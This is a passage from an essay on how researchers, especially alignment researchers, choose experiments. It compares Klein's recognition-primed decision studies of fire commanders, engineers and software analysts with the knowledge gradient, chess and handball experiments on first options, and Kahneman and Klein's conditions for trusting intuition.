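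Reyes and Powell remark that scientists often run the experiment they feel is most likely to succeed. That is what Klein's model would predict if scientists, like fire commanders, mainly ask whether an action will work. Reyes and Powell recommend the experiment that most improves the choice the scientist will make afterwards. They measure this with the knowledge gradient, which for an experiment x is

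KG(x) = E[value of the best option after seeing the result of x] − value of the best option now

The knowledge gradient of experiment x is zero if no possible result would change which option the researcher prefers. The amended recognition model already rules out such experiments, but it gives her only a yes or a no for each one. With a number for each experiment, she can also see when one would teach her far more than another.

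Suppose she now wants to get rid of the harmful answers. She believes that filtering the training data would lower their rate by 6 percentage points, give or take 1, and that mixing in harmless examples would lower it by 5, give or take 3. She can run only one test before choosing, and its result will be uncertain by about 2 points. Filtering looks more likely to succeed, so it is the natural one to test.

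For beliefs that follow a normal distribution, Reyes and Powell give the formula

KG = s [ζ Φ(ζ) + φ(ζ)], with ζ = −(gap to the best other option) / s

Here s is the typical amount by which the test would move her estimate, and Φ and φ are the cumulative normal distribution and the normal density. Testing the filter would move her estimate by only about 0.45 points, while the gap between the methods is 1 point, so the test would almost never change her mind and is worth 0.002 points. Testing the mixture would move her estimate by about 2.5 points, which could easily put the mixture ahead, so that test is worth 0.57 points, nearly 300 times as much.

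A researcher can't calculate the knowledge gradient for one option on its own, because the formula includes the gap between that option and the best alternative. The value of testing the filter depends on what she believes about the mixture. In this respect, the knowledge gradient is a stronger argument for comparing options than Weitzman's index, which she can work out one project at a time.

A researcher also has to know how unsure she is, and people don't always volunteer that. Reyes and Powell asked one team for its best guess at how the current in a light-sensitive device depended on the density of nanoparticles on its surface. The team drew a single curve. They drew a family of possible curves only when the tutors challenged them. The single curve would have made every experiment seem worthless, as if there were nothing left to learn.

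The method's designers point out two weaknesses. A single noisy pass-or-fail test gives so little information that its knowledge gradient can be close to zero, even when a series of such tests would be well worth running. Reyes and Powell compare relying on one such test to judging a baseball player after one turn at bat. To correct for this, they calculate the value of repeating the test several times and divide by the number of repeats. The method also tends to favour extreme settings, such as very high temperatures, where the scientist's model of the process is least reliable.

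For these reasons they leave the final choice to the scientist. In one project they calculated the value of testing each of many probes for a strand of RNA and showed the scientists the whole set. The calculation didn't account for the fact that some of the valuable probes were easier to make because the lab already had the materials. Neither Klein's model nor calculation alone describes this kind of choice, in which a computer compares the options and a person weighs the results against practical knowledge.

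### Options that nobody listed

All of these methods rank options that someone has already thought of. When experiments keep failing, Reyes and Powell advise scientists to consider the decisions they "are not even thinking about". They describe many lucky breakthroughs as accidental decisions, in which someone carried out an experiment incorrectly and it worked. In one case, a graduate student's mistake in ordering a compound led to a breakthrough that nobody would have found by ranking the planned experiments more carefully.

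In the invented case, even a careful comparison between running the control and running another seed would not have led the researcher to consider fixing the scorer. She thought of it because the answers weren't what she expected, and someone can fill in a table of costs and probabilities without writing down what they expect to see.

The chance of finding something unexpected is a reason to run some quick experiments that have no clear place in the ranking. Under the ordering rule, reading transcripts is worthwhile because it has a 20% chance of ending the project. It may be worth more than that, because the researcher can also come across something she wasn't checking for.

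### Advice to compare before committing

Scientists who write about choosing whole projects tend to advise against acting on a first idea. The biologist Uri Alon (2009), in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, calls "taking the first problem that comes to mind" a common mistake. He reasons that a typical project takes years even when it looks doable in months, so a week spent choosing can save months later. New students and postdocs in his lab must wait three months before committing to a problem, and they spend that time reading, talking and planning. Three months is about 8% of a three-year project, so even a modest improvement in the choice would justify the wait.

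Alon compares problems without using probabilities. He plots each one by how feasible it is and how much it would add to knowledge, then crosses out any problem that another one beats on both. The remaining problems form a Pareto front, and the choice among them depends on the person. A new graduate student should take one from the easy end, because early success builds confidence, while the head of a new lab may want a grand challenge that divides into many smaller projects.

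Michael Fischbach, a bioengineer at Stanford, and his late mentor Christopher Walsh developed a framework and a course on choosing research projects, and Fischbach published a paper on it in *Cell* in 2024. According to Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024), he encourages students to brainstorm for months because people usually rush the choice. In the Night Science podcast episode *Michael Fischbach and the scientific decision tree*, he advises "dating" several ideas before settling on one, without getting emotionally attached. He also tells students to be open about risk, since no project worth doing is sure to succeed. That advice fits Weitzman's result, because a student who looks only for safe projects will never try a risky one like B.

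Fischbach gives another reason to compare options, which the calculations above leave out. He has never seen a real project go exactly to plan, and he thinks of planning as choosing a set of paths, so that a researcher forced off one can switch to another. If he is right, the alternatives that a student considered and rejected in the first months still have some value, because she can turn to them if the main plan fails in its second year. A student who went straight to the first workable idea would have to begin the search again.

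The evidence for this advice is thin. Alon draws on his own experience and that of his students and colleagues. Stanford News reports that Fischbach's students value the slower process, but that doesn't show that they made better choices. Alon also admits that many scientists aren't free to choose their problems or can't spend long searching for one.

Fischbach and Alon both keep a role for intuition in choosing a problem. Fischbach gives his students prompts to help them generate ideas, and says it hardly matters which ones they use. Alon asks researchers to listen to an inner voice about what interests them, and he trusts questions that have come back for months or years more than ideas from the last few days. A researcher who starts work on her first good idea can't apply that test, because she has to wait to see whether an idea keeps coming back.

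## Interviews with firefighters, engineers and software analysts

Alon and Fischbach advise scientists on how they should choose, which tells us little about how experienced people actually choose. In 1985 Gary Klein's team went to fire departments to find out. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports that most of the time the commanders had considered only one option. The team had expected commanders to compare two, being too rushed to weigh a full set, and had thought even that guess was radical.

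### Thirty-two incidents

The team interviewed 26 officers from seven fire departments. The officers had 23 years' experience on average, and none had less than 12. Together they described 32 challenging incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak.

Each interview took about two hours. The officer told the whole story, and then the interviewers went back over it with a timeline and a checklist. For each decision, they asked what the officer had known, what other options there were, how long the choice had taken, and what someone less experienced might have done. This was an early form of the critical decision method, which Klein's group adapted from psychologist John Flanagan's 1954 critical incident technique.

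Coding took three to seven hours per incident. The coders marked a decision point wherever the officer could have acted differently, then sorted the resulting 156 points by how the officer had arrived at the action. They kept one enormous fire at an oil pumping station separate from the rest.

| How the officer arrived at the action | Ordinary incidents | Pumping-station fire | All |
|---|---|---|---|
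| Matched a familiar type of situation | 114 | 10 | 124 |
| Matched one remembered incident | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Compared options | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Constructed a new option | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 134 | 22 | 156 |

Matches of either kind account for 127 decisions, or 81%, and comparisons for 18, or 12%. Officers made 122 of the 156 decisions in under a minute. (The running text of the study has slightly different totals in places, such as 16 comparisons instead of 18, but the tables agree with one another.)

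The comparisons were short. One officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned, and chose a hand ladder over what was left of the staircase because the ladder was safer. Another, worried about a gas leak, stood outside an empty house and weighed breaking in against finding the owners or a key. He decided not to break in because he knew the public thought of firefighters as "ax-wielding morons". Officers generally based these choices on one consideration, and nobody went through all the pros and cons.

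One rescue is a clear example of serial evaluation. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, barely conscious, from the supports of a sign while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the usual harness, but it straps on from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over, saw that this would endanger her and his crew, and rejected the harness. He then considered a rescue strap, which had the same problem, and another way of using the strap, which was too complicated to explain. Finally he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, and sent for it. He took less than a minute and never compared one option with another.

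The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, so the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he had a simpler option, which was to tie a rope to her wrists. He had stopped at the first option that looked workable, as the model predicts.

### Fast because they must, or because they can

Klein and colleagues point out that a commander may decide quickly because he has to or because he is able to. To separate these cases, they rated the time pressure at each decision point from 1 to 4, mostly by inferring it from the timeline. At level 4, someone's life was in immediate danger. Officers made 39 decisions at that level and compared options in none of them.

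The level 2 decisions, where the officer had perhaps minutes to spare, are more interesting for research. There were 40 of them in the ordinary incidents, and officers still recognised what to do in 33 and compared options in only five. So most of the recognition on these firegrounds can't be a fallback for when time runs out. A researcher with a free afternoon might start the first control she thinks of because, like these officers, she sees nothing to deliberate about.

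The time estimates, though, cover only the moment of choosing, not the time the officer spent sizing up the fire, which the team concede is often the most important part. For a researcher, sizing up the problem is most of the work. She may spend a day reading plots and transcripts and then pick an experiment in ten seconds, and a coder who timed only those ten seconds would underestimate how much thought went into the choice.

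### How much depends on the counting

The officers rarely thought they were making decisions, so the analysts had to infer most of the decision points. When an officer couldn't name an alternative, the interviewers asked what a novice might be foolish enough to try, and sometimes they had to suggest one themselves. They counted the moment as a decision point if they could find two options.

A moment like that could hardly end up in any category except recognition, so the 81% depends on how many such moments the analysts chose to include. Had they left out half of the matches as too obvious to count, the comparisons would have been 18 out of 92, or 20%. The number of comparisons per incident doesn't have this problem. In the 29 ordinary incidents the team found ten, or about one for every three incidents, which is still rare considering that the officers had picked challenging cases.

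The problem would be worse in a study that applied the same method to researchers. A researcher who sets up a training run also picks a batch size, a file format and a name for the output folder, and she could have chosen each of them differently. If the study counted all of these as decisions, it would class nearly all of her decisions as recognition.

The team did not formally check whether two coders would classify the same decision in the same way, because they judged this impractical given the hours each incident took. Instead, other team members read and criticised every account. These readers included the two principal investigators, who knew what the study was finding.

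The interviews also depend on people being able to report how they decided. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued from laboratory studies that people often have little awareness of what influenced their responses. Klein and colleagues reply that those studies encouraged people to speculate about their motives, whereas the firefighters had to recreate what they had seen, heard and thought at a particular moment. They add that they never simply asked an officer why he did something. Their reply is only partly convincing, since their checklist did cover how the officer had selected the option and what rule he was following.

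The interviewers' stronger reply is that any bias would have favored reports of deliberate comparison. They asked about comparison first and looked for another description only when the officers reported none. An officer who wanted to please them would have supplied some options, but the officers insisted that they had considered nothing else. The interviewers are therefore unlikely to have talked them into the result.

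An interview doesn't rule out a comparison that the officer made without noticing. Klein puts the burden of proof on those who believe in such comparisons, but the tables from his own first study weaken his point that an analysis would hardly fit into a minute. Of the ten comparisons in ordinary incidents, officers made five in under a minute. Klein could fairly answer that these were simple choices, and that nobody scores six options on four criteria in that time. But a researcher who compares options for tonight's run is usually making an equally simple choice, such as preferring one check to another because it is quicker. If people can do this knowingly in less than a minute, they could presumably also do it without remembering it. Klein's case against hidden analysis is therefore much weaker for a quick comparison of two options than for an elaborate one.

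The firefighters' memories may also be unreliable, since thirteen of the 32 incidents had happened more than a year before the interview. In one, a fire captain sprayed water on flames in a house, but the room stayed oddly hot and quiet. He ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed because the main fire was in the basement. He put the decision down to a "sixth sense", and the team inferred that he had noticed a mismatch between the heat, the quiet and the effect of the water. This is plausible, but the fire had happened ten years before the interview, and he had probably told the story many times.

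Klein and colleagues write that they used these interviews to generate hypotheses and that they don't offer the data as firm evidence for the model. Later admirers of the model tend to claim more for the interviews.

### Seven days at a pumping station

The pumping-station fire is the case in the study that most resembles research. On Christmas Eve, with a wind chill of 40 below zero, a tank at an oil and gas pumping station ruptured and caught fire, sending up flames more than 50 feet high. Fire companies came from six small towns, and none had seen anything like it. The site had no water and very little foam. Most of the men wore ski masks against the cold, so it was hard to tell who was in charge.

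The chiefs divided the problem into parts. They let the original fire burn and tried to save a full tank across the highway that had oil burning around its rim. They could send men up the side of the tank with a hose, which had worked in earlier rim fires, or spray foam from a ladder truck on the road. They compared the two options and chose the truck because they judged it less dangerous, but it was too far away and the wind broke up the foam.

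Next they had machine shops make a steel pipe with a hooked neck to hang over the rim. That looked promising until the foam began to burn off. They ordered more foam from several suppliers, but some types turned out to be incompatible. One captain said the chiefs had held so many conferences that he hesitated to name who had made these decisions. After two days of this, they spent the third day planning.

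An earlier set of experts had boasted about their courage, climbed the tank and failed. Eventually the pipeline company brought in two specialists, who arrived at four in the morning and immediately began to size up the fire. The chiefs could see that the specialists knew exactly what to do and where to get the equipment. The fire took a week to contain.

The coders classified ten of the 22 decision points as matches, eight as comparisons and four as newly constructed options. Nine decisions took more than five minutes, while no decision in the ordinary incidents took that long. The team reported that roughly 59% of the decisions were deliberated, but comparisons account for 36%, and adding the constructed options brings the share to 55%.

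At time-pressure level 2, the chiefs at the pumping station compared options in seven of 16 decisions, while officers in ordinary incidents did so in five of 40, so time pressure doesn't explain the difference. The chiefs had no experience of similar fires, and they were deciding as a group. Klein and colleagues suspect that the group discussion accounts for much of the deliberation, but two officers' memories of one fire aren't enough to separate the effect of discussion from that of unfamiliarity.

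Unfamiliar problems and group discussion are both common in alignment research. Like the chiefs, the people who first saw emergent misalignment faced something odd, had no typical action to take and had colleagues to argue with. If unfamiliarity is the main reason people compare options, researchers should do so more when a phenomenon is new and less as the field accumulates cases. If group discussion is the main reason, they should keep comparing options as long as they discuss their experiments together.

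Even at the pumping station, the chiefs recognised what to do at nearly half of the decision points. A chief who has never seen a burning tank farm still knows how to evacuate a street. A new research problem also has many routine parts.

A problem that is unfamiliar to one person may be familiar to a specialist. A group arguing over five possible experiments might do better to look for somebody who has seen the result before.

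### Novices and forest fires

If recognition comes from experience, beginners should compare options more than experts do. Roberta Calderwood, Beth Crandall and Klein tested this in 1987 by interviewing experienced and relatively inexperienced fire commanders, and found that the novices deliberated more over options and recognised less. According to the study's abstract, the commanders compared options side by side at 18% of 104 decision points. Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990) put the share at under 12.5% in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, so the exact figure is uncertain. When the commanders deliberated, they more often considered what was happening than what to do.

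This complicates the advice to make junior researchers list their options. On a fireground, at least, people compared options when they were not yet good at the job. That doesn't mean they became good by comparing less, and novices who have no reliable first idea may be right to look at several.

Taynor and colleagues then studied a setting where people had more time and had to work together. Two observers spent eight days with the commanders at a group of forest fires that took 4,000 people to fight. They used the critical decision method with 17 commanders, who had a median of 24 years' experience, and collected 110 decision points. They also improved the coding by scoring separately how each commander had understood the situation and how he had picked the action. Two coders independently classified 18 of the decision points and agreed on 94% of the actions and 89% of the situations, which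 is reassuring, though the sample is small.

The commanders recognised both the situation and the action in 51% of cases, far below the 81% in the first study. The team had predicted a drop. They warn that part of the drop comes from stricter coding, since the first study would have counted a commander who compared explanations but not actions as recognising. But this explains very little, because their tables include only five such decisions, and counting them as recognition raises 51% to 55%. The slower pace and the need to coordinate with so many people probably account for most of the rest. The median decision took between five minutes and an hour.

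One crew leader used both ways of deciding on the same day. He had 80 people between steep ridges when the smoke that had hidden the fire began to lift. When he heard radio reports of white smoke on their side of the ridge, and then of smoke below them, he ordered everyone down to a creek. He told the interviewers that he "just felt we had better get moving".

At the creek he had time to think. The cliff above gave some protection, but burning logs might roll off it. He spent several minutes weighing staying against moving, and during that time he sent a scout downstream, which was in effect a small experiment. Then he moved. Once everybody was safe, he compared two routes back to camp by time and effort.

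Taynor and colleagues also separated decisions about a commander's own job, such as where to build a fire line, from organisational ones, where he had to allow for the reactions of people he didn't control. For example, he might have to decide how to divide the area's fires between teams, which affected each fire's priority for scarce resources. Commanders compared possible actions much more often when making organisational decisions.

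| Setting | Decision points | Compared actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incidents, first study | 134 | 10 | 7% |
| Pumping-station fire | 22 | 8 | 36% |
| Forest fires, commander's own job | 79 | 30 | 38% |
| Forest fires, organisational | 31 | 19 | 61% |

The team attribute the gap between the last two rows to expertise, because commanders had worked their way up through firefighting and had less practice at negotiating. That may be right, but organisational decisions also affect people who can object, which gives commanders a reason to prepare a comparison of options. A researcher choosing what to run tonight is more like a commander making a firefighting decision, while one dividing her group's compute between three projects is more like a commander making an organisational decision. Researchers probably don't behave like the people in the first row.

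The table also makes the comparisons look more purely analytical than they were, because when a commander used several strategies, the coders recorded the most deliberative one. Of the 54 decisions they classified as involving comparison of situations or actions, 41 also involved some recognition.

The forest-fire study also provides slight evidence about how memory affects these interviews. The observers asked about 50 of the decisions during the fire, nearly all within two days, and about the other 60 three or five months later. Immediate recognition followed by an automatic action made up 38% of the decisions in the early interviews and 23% in the later ones. The difference could be chance (p > 0.09), and the later interviews may have covered different kinds of decision. If the delay caused the difference, people remember more deliberation as time passes, and accounts of the older incidents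 in the first study would understate recognition.

### Engineers and people who read programs

Even firefighters who take their time are dealing with a fire they can see. Klein and Christopher Brezovic's study of design engineers is closer to research. The engineers preferred recognition to comparing options even when they had ample time, which counts against the idea that people start comparing them once they work at a desk without a deadline. But design engineers, like fire commanders, mainly want something that works.

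Reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without its source code, have more in common with experimenters. They form a hypothesis about the program, run it under conditions that test the hypothesis, and revise. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka and colleagues studied 16 of them, each with at least three years' experience, using a modified critical decision method. Participants reopened a program they had recently analysed and repeated their steps on a shared screen while the interviewer asked about each decision, rather than only recalling the case. Two coders reached an agreement of 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

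Fourteen of the 16 participants relied first on earlier experience when deciding where to look. One, who hunted for security flaws in iPhone apps, worked down a prioritised mental list of the system functions that app developers tend to misuse. When nothing looked familiar, participants fell back on simple strategies, such as starting with the largest function in the program. This fallback fits neither account of choice very well, because a person who opens the largest function hasn't recognised anything or weighed what she might learn from each function. Researchers have similar habits, such as reading the examples on which a model did worst.

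Some of the cases follow Klein's model closely and also look like good experimental practice. In one, a participant had a single idea and an easy test that could prove it wrong. He thought he recognised a standard encryption method, Blowfish, inside a piece of malware, so he downloaded a public version, compared the structure of the two, and ran both on a file full of zeros to see whether the outputs matched.

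Participants also compared options, mostly when choosing a method. Nine read code line by line when the alternatives would have taken too much effort. One of them, who was studying software from a cheap camera, read it on screen because setting up a way to run it would have taken a while. Five weighed the convenience of a tool that translates the program into more readable code against the errors it introduces. The study doesn't give the number of decisions of each type, so the table doesn't include it.

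Re-enacting a case makes a person less likely to leave out the steps she does automatically, but her knowledge of how it ended is still a problem. Sessions lasted 70 minutes on average, while the original work had taken between several hours and several weeks. The interviewer encouraged participants to include steps that had led nowhere, but they can't have included many in that time.

*Code Review as Decision-Making* avoided both recall and hindsight by observing people as they decided. One researcher sat beside ten developers at a software company through 34 real reviews of colleagues' code. The developers thought aloud, and the researchers split the transcripts into 1,159 segments and coded the question behind each one. In 612 segments, just over half, the developer was trying to understand or assess the code. Only 179, or 15%, concerned what to do next. Like firefighters, the developers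 put much more effort into sizing up the situation than into choosing an action.

The researchers found the process similar to recognition-primed decision making. But they coded the questions developers asked, which doesn't show whether a developer deciding what to do next was considering one action or several. Thinking aloud may also have changed what the developers did. They were told to treat the observer as a new colleague and explain how they worked, and people explaining a choice to a newcomer are likely to give more reasons than they needed to make it.

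Developers most clearly compared options before starting a review, when they opened the list of changes waiting for them. One tried to work out which colleague most needed an answer, and would put a change that someone had worked on for a long time ahead of the others. A software architect asked himself whether anyone else could do the review. Another developer said, "I usually take the oldest."

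The fireground coders had a category for choosing among options that somebody else had supplied, but none of the 156 decisions fell into it, since firefighters aren't handed a list of options at a fire. The developers had a list in front of them every day, and at least some of them compared the entries. So whether a researcher compares experiments may depend partly on whether she keeps a list of them. If her group has a shared document of proposed runs, she is likely to compare them when she opens it, but if she has only last night's plot in front of her, she may run the first experiment it brings to mind.

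## Experiments on first options and on when intuition can be trusted

Klein's interviews suggest that experienced commanders rarely compare one action with another. But the interviews can't show whether the commanders' first ideas were good, since nobody can fight the same fire twice. This is Collins's main criticism in *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*, a review of Klein's 1998 book. He writes that Klein's evidence that experience turns into expertise is mostly that novices in these jobs are lost, and that a simple statistical rule might be a better comparison than novices.

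Chess allows a stricter test, because an experimenter can show many players the same position, record in order every move they think of, and have grandmasters or a computer grade each one.

### First moves in chess

In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) asked players to suggest moves in a given position and then rated the moves. The first move a player suggested was usually good enough to play, as Klein's model predicts.

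Seven years earlier, Calderwood, Klein and Crandall studied how time pressure affects the moves of stronger and weaker players. If strong players rely mainly on recognition, hurrying them should do little harm, because recognition takes almost no time. Collins reports that time limits barely hurt the masters' play but ruined the novices'.

Tournament records provide similar evidence. In blitz chess, players have about five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time, yet their blitz results account for up to 81% of the variation in their ratings. But because both players are short of time, this shows only that the same people still win. They could all be playing worse than usual.

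In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave chess players tactical problems and five minutes to think, then compared the move each player first proposed with the one they finally chose. Stronger players proposed better first moves, as Klein would expect. On complex positions, though, players at every level tended to improve on their first move.

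These findings are compatible because Klein and his co-authors asked whether the first move was acceptable, while Moxley and colleagues asked whether the player could do better. An expert's first move can be playable and still worse than the one she would choose after five minutes of thought. A researcher about to start an overnight run can spare those minutes, so Moxley's result matters more to her than to a fire commander.

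Players also seem to know roughly when thinking will help. In ten-minute games they spend more time, on average, on positions where a deep search would find a much better move than a shallow one. This resembles the quick test that Cohen and colleagues describe, in which people stop to examine their first idea only when a mistake would matter.

An adequate first idea can also get in the way of a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, and *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* describes an experiment on it with expert and novice players. The positions suggested a familiar move, which most players said they considered first. Both groups found it harder to rule the move out when it was second-rate than when it was a blunder. Eight experts and eight novices chose the second-rate move. Two of the experts and four of the novices hadn't noticed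 that it failed to force checkmate, and the others thought it would at least improve White's position.

Mental simulation has the same weakness when a researcher is choosing an experiment, because imagining that the experiment runs smoothly gives her no reason to look for a more informative one.

### Handball players and their later ideas

In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) tested first options in sport, where players have much less time. They proposed that people think of options roughly in order of how well they suit the situation, so an experienced player can generate a few and take the first. They asked handball players to name their options in a game situation and then choose one. About 60% chose the first option they had named. In this and a follow-up study, players who named one or two options chose correctly more often than players who named five or six.

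Players keep searching when they don't see a good pass, so long lists of options will be more common among weaker players and in harder situations. These results therefore don't establish that thinking of more options makes people choose worse. In a later test of the same idea, people took their first option on 70% of trials, and their earlier options were again better than their later ones. But they would not have done better on average by naming only one option. People who took their first option decided faster and felt more confident, but their decisions were no better.

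Whether looking further helps depends on how well a person can tell good options from bad ones. Suppose a player's first idea is right in 60% of situations, and in another 25% she would think of the right one if she kept looking. If looking further makes her abandon a right first idea one time in ten, she loses 6 percentage points. She still gains overall if she chooses the right later idea in at least a quarter of the situations where she finds one. If she abandons a right first idea three times in ten, she loses 18 points and has to choose the right later idea in more than 72% of those situations to gain overall.

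A handball player has a moment to make that judgement, while a researcher can work out what each experiment would cost or ask a colleague. *An adaptive toolbox approach to the route to expertise in sport* (de Oliveira, Lobinger and Raab, 2014) advises a broad search for options in chess and suggests a narrow one in sports with more time pressure. Choosing an overnight run is closer to chess, since the researcher has time to compare options.

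Grading choices in either game is not much like grading experiments. An engine can grade a chess move from the board alone, but the quality of an experiment depends on what the researcher already knows. A benign control, for example, is valuable until somebody has run it, and then nearly worthless. A chess player also learns the result of a game within hours. So the experiments show that practice can produce good first options in a task with known good answers and quick results, but researchers often have neither.

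### Two conditions for skilled intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to work out whose hunches deserve trust. Kahneman, a psychologist, had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but his feeling of confidence persisted. He and Klein expected to disagree about many things, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition.

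The environment has to be regular enough to learn, with stable links between signs a person could notice and what happens next. Burning buildings qualify because there are very likely early signs that one is about to collapse. Share prices don't qualify because they would already reflect any useful public sign. A regular environment can still involve luck. Poker players, for example, can learn which bets are good even though they lose many of them.

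The person also needs enough practice, with quick and clear feedback. By one estimate, chess masters need 10,000 hours of practice and knowledge of 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, though most skills take less.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which of his patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true. A researcher can do something similar if she is sure that an effect exists, keeps adjusting the prompts until it appears, and then remembers it as a correct hunch.

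Even people with real skill tend to be better at some tasks in their field than others. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly, and weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail. Chess players perform about one standard deviation of skill better in positions from the openings they specialise in, so a grandmaster outside his openings plays like an ordinary master. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is the rule. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether a researcher has good intuition without naming the kind of decision.

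### Later tests in chess

Later chess experiments are relevant to the practice condition because they compare players at different levels. Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, gave four positions to 34 players, most of them from a European university championship. Each player had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 more to list other candidates, and then four minutes to choose a final move. Two grandmasters, with help from a chess engine, graded the moves from 1 for a blunder to 5 for the best move.

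The ten masters gained nothing from the extra time, while weaker players did. Players listed about three moves on average, and quality fell from the first to the second to the third. Masters didn't list reliably fewer moves than anyone else, so their advantage was in which moves came to mind. The result for masters doesn't refute Moxley and colleagues, because the study used only four positions and a master whose 15-second move had already earned a 5 couldn't score any higher.

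Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the design with 92 players recruited through the German Chess Association. Those with a classical rating averaged about 2,000, against roughly 2,500 for the masters in the earlier experiment. The lower-rated players' first moves weren't clearly better than their later ones, even though they were strong players by ordinary standards and chess is about as regular as any human activity. But their quick choices were no worse than their considered ones, so thinking longer improved their choices little on these positions. One position had six good moves, which left less room to improve.

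Neither experiment tests the regularity condition, because both used only chess. The evidence for that condition comes mainly from comparing professions. In a 1992 review, James Shanteau found real expertise among physicists, mathematicians and astronomers, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. This is mildly encouraging for scientists, but it doesn't show that they are good at choosing what to study.

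### How many cases a researcher sees in a year

Decisions about what to run next are at least partly regular, because the same faults recur, such as scorers that miscount or training text that leaks into answers, and they leave signs that a person can learn. These decisions are also frequent. The figures below are rough guesses for someone who runs experiments 150 days a year and makes three real choices on each of those days, not counting minor ones like batch sizes and file names.

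| Kind of choice | Made in a year | Clear result within the year |
|---|---|---|
| Quick checks, taking minutes or hours | 350 | 250 |
| Overnight or longer runs | 100 | 50 |
| Projects | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 |

A result is clear here if the researcher learns whether the step ran and whether it answered her question. She seldom learns whether a different experiment would have answered it better, because she ran only the one she chose. A chess player, by contrast, can use an engine to evaluate the moves she didn't make.

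Fire command is a useful yardstick for how much practice intuition needs. The most experienced commander in Warsaw had 1,256 hours of command in total, with feedback of middling quality (Krasuski, 2015, *Conditions for Normative Decision Making at the Fire Ground*). A researcher who spent an hour of each working day choosing and interpreting experiments would pass that in under six years. Krasuski thinks skilled intuition takes tens of thousands of hours, so even this commander falls far short. That seems too strict, because Kahneman and Klein say most skills take less practice than chess mastery, and because commanders also learn from fires they attend without commanding, or only imagine and discuss.

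The difference in numbers affects how long it takes to learn which choices work. If one kind of choice works out 50% of the time and another 30%, a researcher needs about 24 cases of each to have a 90% chance that her own record ranks them correctly. She would have enough in two months if all of her 300 clear results a year bore on this comparison. In practice they are spread over many kinds of situation, and if only one in 20 is relevant, she needs a little over three years.

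If the two kinds of choice are projects, and she finishes two a year, she needs 24 years. That assumes she finds out promptly how each one turned out, but a project's outcome can take years to become clear and depends partly on luck and on what other groups publish in the meantime. The cues may also become outdated. A researcher who learned in 2020 which projects succeeded did so before anyone had seen emergent misalignment.

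Supervisors can learn faster. A supervisor who closely follows ten projects a year would have 48 cases in about five years, though she would still have to wait to find out how each project turned out. Reading adds cases too, but published papers rarely describe abandoned projects, so a reader sees mostly successes.

Based on these estimates, a researcher with several years of practice has reason to trust her first idea when the next step is of a familiar kind. She has much less reason to trust it when she is studying a new phenomenon or choosing a project.

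### Why feeling sure is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein agree that people can't tell their skilled hunches from their unskilled ones by how confident they feel. People don't know where either kind of hunch came from, and their confidence depends largely on whether the available information is consistent, even when it is poor or repetitive. If the invented researcher has three plots showing a jump in harmful answers, and all three use the same faulty scorer, their agreement will make her surer without giving her any more evidence.

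People often don't check a first answer even when checking is easy. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people immediately think it costs 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. About half of the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard get it wrong.

Training in research doesn't remove the problem. In a study published in 1971, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked expert methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would want in various experiments. The experts relied on intuition and chose badly, although they knew the rules. Kahneman and Tversky advised calculating the sample size instead.

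The same advice applies to the hypothetical researcher once she has thrown out the pasted training text. She has 8 harmful answers in 200, compared with 4 before fine-tuning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 2% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level, she would need about 1,140 answers from each model, nearly six times what she has. Someone who had run dozens of such evaluations could easily feel that 200 was enough.

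Klein believes that the experts he studied are less prone to overconfidence. He cites weather forecasters and engineers, who tend to refuse questions outside their field. He and Kahneman note that such professions have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Researchers have some of these when they debug a training run and almost none when they choose a project.

The two men also agree that experts are good at noticing when something breaks a familiar pattern, but that people are poor at judging where their own hunches come from. A researcher therefore has reason to act on a feeling that a plot looks wrong, even if she can't yet say why, but less reason to trust a feeling that a project will work.

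Simple formulas often beat people when the cues are weak, mainly because a formula uses the cues consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which formulas did better in 63, people did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. But a formula needs a measurable outcome and a body of similar past cases, and projects in a young research field have few of either.

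Both men favor Klein's premortem for decisions like these. Before a team commits to a plan, its members imagine that the project has been a disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. They then take turns reading out their reasons, starting with the leader. People can think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain, and junior members are invited to voice their doubts. The method doesn't require anyone to compare projects, so a researcher can use it on her first idea.

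## Scientists observed while they choose experiments

Psychologists have recorded scientists while they planned their work, though nobody can grade a scientist's first idea for an experiment the way a chess engine grades a move. In *How scientists think*, Kevin Dunbar describes a year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He followed 19 scientists (12 postdocs, five graduate students and two technicians) and the four professors who ran the laboratories.

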